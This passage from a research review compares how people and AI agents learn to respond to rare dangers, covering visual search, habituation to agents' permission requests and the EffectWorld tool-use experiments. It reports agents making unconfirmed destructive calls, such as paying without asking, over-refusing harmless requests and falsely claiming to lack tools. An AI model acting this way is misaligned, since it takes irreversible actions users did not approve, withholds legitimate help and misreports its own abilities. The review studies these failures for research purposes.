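Feedback appears to make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies where people learned after every display whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. So the immediate feedback that teaches people which cues are valid can also make them less willing to report a danger.

Without feedback, the effect can shrink or reverse. In some experiments, people classifying one item at a time widen their definition of a category as examples of it become rare. Song and Wolfe found no such reversal for road hazards. On a danger scale from 0 to 1, the level at which drivers were equally likely to answer "hazard" or "no hazard" rose by 0.30 with feedback and 0.13 without it.

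Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many misses are motor errors, made because people who almost always answer "absent" start to press that button too quickly. People can catch many of these mistakes if they get a chance to correct their last answer. In Song and Wolfe's data, a chance to correct hardly changed the overall shift (0.28 compared with 0.30). It may have helped with the most dangerous hazards, for which rarity added 6 percentage points to the miss rate instead of 12, but a driver who presses the wrong pedal may not have time to correct the mistake.

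A more recent proposal is that people miss rare targets because they get bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Once their statistical models included mind wandering, prevalence did little to improve predictions of accuracy.

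Dewis and colleagues still conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect, because models that included it often fitted almost as well. They gave participants no feedback on accuracy, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller criterion shifts without feedback. Mind wandering might therefore explain most misses in a monotonous task without feedback, but fewer in other tasks.

### Rare outcomes in choices from experience

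People doing a visual search know what they are looking for, but in many everyday decisions they first have to discover that a danger exists. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues studied such "decisions from experience", in which people learn the odds by trying the options.

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the usual experiment. A person sees two buttons on a screen, and each click draws a payoff from a hidden distribution. In one version, the person clicks as often as they like at no cost and then makes a single choice that counts. Researchers compare these choices with those of people who read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. People typically give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them through experience, as *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* summarizes.

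Small samples explain part of this. The chance that someone who samples ten outcomes never meets an event with a 1% probability is

*0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.904*,

or about 90%. After 100 samples it is still 37%, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of meeting the event at least once.

Suppose a shortcut at work saves one minute each time but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that takes 200 minutes to clean up. On average, the shortcut loses a minute per use (1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1). Yet about 90% of the people who try it ten times will have seen only savings. The other 10% will have had an accident in at least one of their ten tries, which is at least ten times the true rate. The accident rate averaged over everyone is still 1%, but most people would conclude from their own experience that the shortcut is safe.

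Unrepresentative samples can't fully explain why people give rare events too little weight when choosing. *Self-truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* cites studies in which people did this even though they overestimated how often the events occurred. People may give more weight to recent outcomes, which usually don't include a rare event.

Severity only partly protects people here, as in the road clips. In the experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people underweighted a rare outcome less if it was also the most extreme one, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity.

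People also choose differently depending on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience when no outcome is rare. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, used risky options with two equally likely outcomes. People who read the odds usually take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, but those who learned from experience took more risks to make gains. Some of the difference must therefore have causes other than rare outcomes, such as how people remember outcomes.

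### Warnings that become routine

People can learn from a written warning about a danger they have never faced, but they respond less the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) used fMRI in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* and found that brain responses to security warnings also weaken with repetition.

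Someone who remembers a message has no need to read it again, so a shorter look isn't always careless. But it is risky, because the next message may be different. According to *When information security depends on font size*, habituation can carry over to warnings a person has never seen if they look like familiar notifications.

Requests for permission from AI agents create good conditions for habituation because they look alike and can arrive every few seconds. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle these requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose several statements:

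| Statement | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Checks the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focuses on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Refuses blanket permission and prefers to decide each time | 22.4% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain commands or credentials off limits. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said reviewing everything defeated the purpose of working faster.

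Most respondents believed they still paid attention when it mattered. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. People also took reversibility into account. One, for example, relied on backups and Git so that mistakes could be undone, and preferred to carry out justified deletions personally.

These are volunteers' own accounts of their behaviour, and the volunteers may have had unusually strong views on the subject. People can act quite differently from how they say they do. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code's auto mode, the paid testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, perhaps because these were rare and came among ordinary requests.

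Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But with a rate that high, past approvals are a poor guide to what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that a tool that learns from them could treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences.

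### Cues that an attacker controls

Attackers who send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing information or opening a harmful link, can learn which cues readers rely on and change their emails to avoid them, whereas traffic does not adapt to what drivers have learned. Suppose half of phishing emails and 5% of genuine ones contain spelling mistakes. A mistake then multiplies the odds that an email is phishing by ten. If attackers start to write as well as everyone else, spelling mistakes no longer distinguish the two. A reader who still relies on them will reject genuine emails that contain mistakes and trust phishing emails that don't. In terms of the lens model, the validity of the cue has dropped to zero while the reader's use of it has stayed the same.

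*Predicting User Susceptibility to Phishing Based on Multidimensional Features* classified 609 of 1,105 volunteers (55%) as deceived after they received legitimate and phishing emails. It suggests that certain cues in the messages discourage people from examining the content systematically. But the volunteers reported on a questionnaire whether they would click on the links, so the 55% isn't a rate of real clicks.

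In other experiments, people sort emails. The test in *It's the deceiver and the receiver* has 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones, so researchers can count false alarms as well as misses. But it shows little about how well people use some cues, such as a suspicious sender domain, which only one email had.

People probably miss more attacks in their own inboxes than in such tests. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* also used equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, told participants the purpose of the study and gave them unlimited time. All three conditions make people more likely to notice an attack. Realistic proportions are hard to achieve in an experiment because, if 1% of emails were phishing, each person would have to read 2,000 emails to see 20 phishing ones.

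### Attempts to reduce these failures

Knowing about the low-prevalence effect doesn't seem to prevent it. In one of the experiments that Song and Wolfe reanalysed, half of the drivers heard about the effect beforehand, and they missed rare hazards just as the others did. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several other remedies that researchers have tried:

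| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they answer | The effect remained |
| Showing people which areas they had not yet looked at | No more thorough search and no smaller effect |
| Showing half of the items at a time | The effect remained |
| Recording people on video | Better detection overall, but the same gap between rare and common targets |
| Having two people search | Mixed results |
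| Asking which item looks most like the target | The effect disappeared, but people had to pick something even when no target was present |
| Asking the same question, then whether that item really is a target | The effect returned |

Making targets less rare works better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, and the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with common targets and feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

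Becker and colleagues instead scattered known targets throughout the task and gave feedback on each. In their eye-tracking experiment, people found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without the inserted ones. False alarms did not rise, but they were already very rare in this simple letter search.

When people searched for both a T and an O but the inserted targets were always the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Their eye movements suggested that this was because they first looked at items that resembled the letter inserted most often.

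Many airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images to train and monitor screeners. This might help screeners find similar weapons, but some kinds of danger are far rarer than danger overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport screening game in which players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognize. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting cases in breast screening was no better than having two people check each image.

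Incentives help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal, but prevalence affected their performance more than reward did. False feedback that exaggerates how often people miss targets can also help, but it works by misleading them about how common the targets are, which would be hard to sustain in a real job.

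On building sites, checklists could remind workers of hazards they tend to overlook. Uddin and colleagues suggest adding pressure, chemical and radiation hazards to the forms workers use to plan a job, but they haven't tested this. They also cite research suggesting that checklists can lead people to look only for what is listed. As with inserted targets, people may get better at finding the dangers someone has chosen for them but remain poor at finding others.

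Telling people the odds corrects for small samples, but they may then give a rare danger too much weight instead of too little. It also requires someone to know the odds.

Redesigned warnings can interrupt a habit, at least temporarily. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* (2026) reports that fraud warnings made people take longer over mobile payments. The delay was greatest at medium risk and smaller at high risk, where a pause would be most useful. Taking longer also doesn't guarantee a better decision.

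Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents' permission requests show whether an action can be rolled back, and that stronger warnings be reserved for actions that can't. Users would then see fewer prominent warnings and might become less habituated to them, but this depends on correctly labeling which actions are reversible.

Users who set rules in advance can still face repeated requests. In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote their own rules set most of them to "ask", which brought the decisions back to them during the run. They blocked less overreach than people who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

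## How models learn risk cues, compared with people

Drivers learn many of their risk cues on the road. A language model learns first from text, then from further training on examples or rewards, and it can also use information in its prompt. Training can make a model more careful with particular actions, as WebGuard's fine-tuning results and OpenAI's training against overwriting users' edits show. It's harder to tell which features of an action the model has learned to respond to. To investigate this, the EffectWorld experiments (Kovalenko and Redchych, October 2026) trained a model on one set of tools and tested it on another.

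### Four effects and a rule about asking

EffectWorld's training environment is a simulated office where an agent uses 18 tools to manage contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool has one of four declared effects:

| Effect | What the call does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the value is already known |
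| Read | Looks something up | Find events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The destructive class is broader than "irreversible" in the sense used here, since it includes purchases that a shop might refund.

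The prompt tells the model to confirm before any irreversible action, but by default it doesn't show the tools' declared effects. A scripted user approves every message it recognises as a proposal. Afterwards, a program replays the recorded calls from the same starting state and checks whether the agent finished the task, whether anything else changed, and whether a confirmed proposal preceded each destructive call. The tools' declared effects determine which calls need confirmation, so no person or language model has to judge the run. However, the scripted user also approves proposals to act on the wrong item, and these count as confirmed.

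### From office tools to a shop

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, it made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending messages.

Kovalenko and Redchych then fine-tuned the model on correct runs of 2,988 other office tasks, mixed with public examples of tool use. This removed nearly all the unconfirmed calls and raised task success from 53% to 99%. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar office tasks. When a user requested a cancellation and said there was no need to ask, the fine-tuned versions correctly went ahead in at least 96% of cases, compared with 32% before, so they had not simply learned to ask every time.

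The next test used an online shop with 547 tasks and 17 tools that had not appeared in training. The rules were the same, and the destructive calls were those that placed or cancelled an order or requested a refund.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7 | 74.4% |
| Office tasks and public examples | 37 | 79.0% |
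| The same, with unsuitable public examples filtered out | 24 | 82.6% |
| Filtered data, with effects displayed and some tools renamed | 19 | 83.9% |

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate asking first with tool names. It never saw the tools' declared effects in the main training runs, so it could learn to ask before deleting an event or sending an email without learning what those actions have in common.

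But the rise from about 7 to between 24 and 37 suggests that fine-tuning also weakened some caution the model already had, since a habit that merely failed to transfer would have left the count about the same. On purchase tasks, the original model handled 75% correctly, while the fine-tuned versions handled only 21% to 39% correctly, mostly because they paid without asking. One possible reason is that most calls in the training data needed no confirmation, so the model treated unfamiliar tools as if they needed none either.

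Counts also rose in three smaller or similar-sized models, from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39. However, these models completed only 8% to 14% of the shopping tasks before fine-tuning, so they may rarely have reached the payment step. This doesn't explain the rise for Qwen3-4B, which was already completing most of the tasks.

### Displaying effects and changing names

To test the explanation, Kovalenko and Redchych wrote each tool's effect into its description and gave the office tools different names in a third of the simulated training runs. The model then made 19 unconfirmed calls in the shop instead of 24, and the share of purchases it made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Both changes were in the expected direction, but the difference in rule violations per task was not statistically significant. Retraining another version of the model with a new random seed changed its number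 of unconfirmed calls from 16 to 53, so a difference of five is weak evidence.

The test also changed the tools' names and descriptions together, so it can't show which mattered. A cleaner test would keep the descriptions fixed and rename every tool in every training run.

Showing models a tool's effects without special training does not seem to help either. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), a follow-up from November, added effect hints to the tools in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark. It gave no instruction to use the hints, and none of the eight models tested changed measurably. With the hints, the number of destructive calls beyond those in the reference solutions fell from 201 to 193 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and rose from 256 to 301 for Qwen3-8B.

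The models could probably tell from the descriptions what the tools did. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model of the same size chose the right tool every time even after labels such as `tool_00` replaced the names. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) reports that hiding tool names lowered an agent's success only from 74.0% to 73.5%, while hiding key words in the descriptions lowered it to 63.4%. However, a model may use the description to choose a tool but rely on the name, or another cue, when deciding whether to ask before using it.

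### Training on examples of mistakes

Kovalenko and Redchych also made pairs of responses to the same situation, such as proposing a deletion versus carrying it out immediately, and trained the model to avoid the worse response in each pair. They compared three methods with a control version that received the same amount of extra training on good examples only.

| Extra training | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop | Shopping tasks completed |
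|---|---|---|
| Good examples only (control) | 24 | 83.7% |
| Unlikelihood training, which makes the bad response less probable | 16 | 62.9% |
| Negative preference optimization, which limits how far that probability is pushed down | 16 | 71.3% |
| Direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer the good response to the bad one | 5 | 67.1% |

The version with the fewest unconfirmed calls completed 16.6 percentage points fewer tasks than the control. An unconfirmed destructive call already makes a task count as failed, so the lower success must come from other mistakes. Some occurred because training also discouraged correct actions that resembled a penalized one. For example, the training pairs penalized handling items one at a time when a single call would do. After unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to a cart fell from 96% to 30%.

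The one exception to this trade-off was a version trained only on pairs that penalized needless refusals. It made 16 unconfirmed calls and completed 87.8% of the shopping tasks, but it became much worse at recognizing requests that none of its tools could serve.

### How far the EffectWorld results extend

EffectWorld tests only models with up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained small add-on modules rather than all of each model's weights, used a single training environment with template requests, and trained the main versions only once. The results show that a small model can look perfectly careful with familiar tools but become less careful with new ones. Nobody has run the same test on much larger commercial models, so the results don't establish whether their caution also depends on tool names.

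Results from other studies differ on how well safety training transfers. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Both teachers were similarly easy to imitate on the training tasks, but safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. One of the agents was a Llama 3.2 language model working with customer records.

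In contrast, *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using 55 file-system tasks and tested them on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and online shops. One defence cut the attack success rate from 41.0–63.4%, depending on the model, to 15.9–33.6%, and the paper's own method did better in nearly every setting. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) found that a learned risk score also worked on tools absent from its training data, which suggests that it had learned from tool descriptions. These systems were built specifically to assess risk, whereas EffectWorld taught a model to pause at a certain point in its work, so the skill it taught may not transfer in the same way.

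### Four causes of failure in people and models

Research on people suggests four reasons why a learner might fail to respond to a danger. Models fail in comparable ways, but the evidence does not establish that the mechanism is the same.

| Cause | What happens in people | What happens in models | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples of rare harm | They often choose as if the harm were rarer than it is | Some older models do too, but mainly follow the latest outcome | Similar outcome, different process |
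| Late or absent feedback | They get away with mistakes and don't learn from them | Training may score the task but not the damage | Similar outcome, and people's errors can enter models through labels |
| Surface cues that stop being valid | They keep trusting the old cue | They respond to a word or name from training | Closest match, but no direct test of a shared mechanism |
| Recognition without response | Novice drivers see a hazard but respond late | A network encodes a hazard but its plan doesn't avoid it | Similar outcome, probably different causes |

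### Rare harm

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave people and two language models the same repeated choices. In one task, option A always gave 0 points. Option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per choice. Neither the people nor the models were told the odds, but after each of 100 choices they were shown the results of both options.

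People chose the losing option B 71% of the time, and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history. On average, both acted as if the large loss were rarer than it was.

Models and people chose very differently after a loss. The models avoided B on the next choice and then almost immediately returned to it. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after a loss, and then gradually became more wary, as if they thought another loss was due. Across four tasks, picking whichever option had paid more in the previous round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices but only 67% of people's. Following that rule means choosing B about 90% of the time, because B pays more in 90% of rounds.

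The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now old. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 newer models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, either stating the odds or showing a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff in both versions. Conversational models changed their choices much more when given a list instead of the odds.

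With a list, all the leading models moved away from the choices that maximize the average payoff, while people moved slightly towards them. The two studies tested only learning within a prompt, so they don't show what a model learns from rare disasters in its training data.

### Missing feedback

Like a driver whose mistake has no consequences for them, a deployed model learns nothing from a bad decision alone, because its weights don't change when a user loses a file. It can learn from the loss only if a developer uses the incident in later training or someone adds it to a prompt.

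Models get plenty of feedback during training, but only on what the developer measures. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that the scripted users in the Berkeley benchmark never answer questions, so a model that asks before deleting or paying fails that turn. In the basic set of conversations, 322 of 734 turns call for a destructive action without confirmation. A developer who selected models by this score would favour those that don't ask. However, the users in these conversations have already requested the actions, so asking again would often be unnecessary.

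People's errors can also reach a model through the labels it learns from. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 people look for cancerous cells in images of blood. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Participants also received feedback on a separate set of images, in which the share was either 20% or 50%.

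When 20% of the cells were cancerous and people answered yes or no, the combined labels of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Image classifiers trained on these labels missed 24%, so they learned most of the human bias from the labels, without the experience that produced it in people. Balanced feedback reduced the misses of both people and classifiers but led to more false alarms.

Adding more people doesn't always help. In an earlier experiment where 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them. If each person is independently right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability

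*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*.

With *p* = 0.489, this is about 0.484, so three people would miss slightly more than one person would. The models were image classifiers rather than language models, but the same could happen to any model that learns from human risk labels.

### Cues that stop being valid

Models can keep using a cue after it stops being reliable, as people do when they still judge phishing emails by their spelling. Experimenters can produce this effect deliberately.

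*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained a model on harmful requests and attached a refusal statement only to those that contained a particular word, such as "kill" or "steal". The model then more often refused harmless requests that contained the same word, while its answers to other requests hardly changed. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that refusals of harmless requests became less common as the researchers reworded the requests to be less like the harmful training examples.

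EffectWorld produced an example by accident, because some of its public training data contained stock phrases saying that the agent lacked a suitable tool. The first fine-tuned version then answered 374 of 400 simple requests without making the necessary tool call, often saying that it had no access to a tool it had just been given. It still completed more than 99% of the familiar office tasks, so those tasks did not reveal the problem.

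Models are more likely to adopt a cue that is reliable in training. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents on prompts with irrelevant cues that tended to accompany a particular tool. The agents learned to respond to the cues, but this effect largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. It also disappeared when training rewarded the agents for judging correctly whether they needed the tool.

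People and models are most alike here, since the lens model's distinction between a cue's validity and its use applies to both. But the studies don't compare how people and models learn or unlearn a cue. Developers can also break a misleading correlation by choosing the training examples, whereas a driver can't choose how often a parked van has a child behind it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, trains a safety classifier on pairs of texts that share a topic and sensitive words but differ in intent.

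### Seeing a danger without avoiding it

Novice drivers sometimes look at a hazard as early as experienced drivers do but respond later. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports a similar failure in a driving model that processes camera images and writes out reasoning before it plans a path. A probe reliably detected whether a hazard was present from the model's internal representation of the scene. Yet in every matched scene with a hazard 8 to 12 metres ahead, the planned path entered the space the hazard occupied. At 8 metres, most plans slowed the car nearly to a stop, but too late.

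The planned speed depended far more on the car's recent motion than on the camera image or the written reasoning. Chen and colleagues similarly found that a language model's internal safety judgment had little effect on its tool call. Novices' delay, by contrast, may occur because they need stronger evidence before they call something a hazard.

Tang and colleagues found language agents that identified a risk when asked and took it anyway, but people who oversee agents can fail to recognize a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents' work on code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but missed defects because they never produced the evidence that would have revealed them. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed many defects as on tasks where they missed few. Prompting them to act more would not have been enough, because they were already checking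 the work without recognizing the problem.

### People and models on the same hazards

Few studies test people and models on the same hazards, and hardly any involve tool calls. The most relevant is Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. But the classifier had only a single task and isn't subject to fatigue, so the gap doesn't show that people understand commands less well.

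With time to study each case, people and models can agree quite closely. *CAREFUL-Bench* had its two authors and two Claude models independently judge which of 49 state-changing functions were destructive. The two people agreed on 43 functions and the two models on 48, while agreement between a person and a model ranged from 39 to 46. Both people disagreed with both models on three functions. Only the models counted overwriting a file and filing a support ticket as destructive, and only the people counted removing an empty directory. Two people and two related models are too few to support a general conclusion, but the disagreements seem to be more about definitions than about what the functions do.

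Other comparisons point in different directions:

- Five language models rated cybersecurity risks lower than human participants did, according to *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026). The study compared opinions with opinions, so it can't show which group was closer to the true risk.
- *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) reports that models were still 18.2% behind people, though both did poorly on most tasks. The researchers had to exclude Gemini 2.5 Pro because it refused to answer more than 90% of the time.
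- An older crash-prediction system, which was not a language model, anticipated crashes at least 1.02 seconds earlier than drivers watching the same 50 videos, as *A Gaze Data-based Comparative Study to Build a Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) found.

### Objections to the comparison

The problem of small samples, which explains much about people who learn by trying things, may matter less for models, because they can learn about a danger without experiencing it. A model is trained on text about deleted databases and lost savings before it makes its first tool call. Without any training on EffectWorld, Qwen3-4B usually asked before paying in the shop. People learn from text too, and one developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. But neither people nor models can learn from general reading whether a particular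 file has a backup.

Models are also much easier to test. An experimenter can run a model on thousands of matched cases and reset it after each one, whereas a person remembers the first version of a scene when the second appears. *AURA-Eval* (2026), for example, builds pairs of scenarios with the same goal and structure that differ in whether there is a safe way to do what the user asked. Such tests can isolate a model's cues more precisely than most studies of people. However, 40 runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of 40 people, because they show how much that model's answers vary but not how much models differ from one another.

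Finally, much of the research on hazard perception is about time. Drivers in some experiments saw a road for a third of a second, while an agent can usually reread a command before issuing it, so its mistakes usually can't have the same cause as a driver's late button press. A driving model is an exception because, like a person, it has to plan before the car reaches the hazard. Models without such a time limit can still fail to perceive a hazard. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) found that models recognized most kinds of household hazard better when given written data about the scene as well as images.
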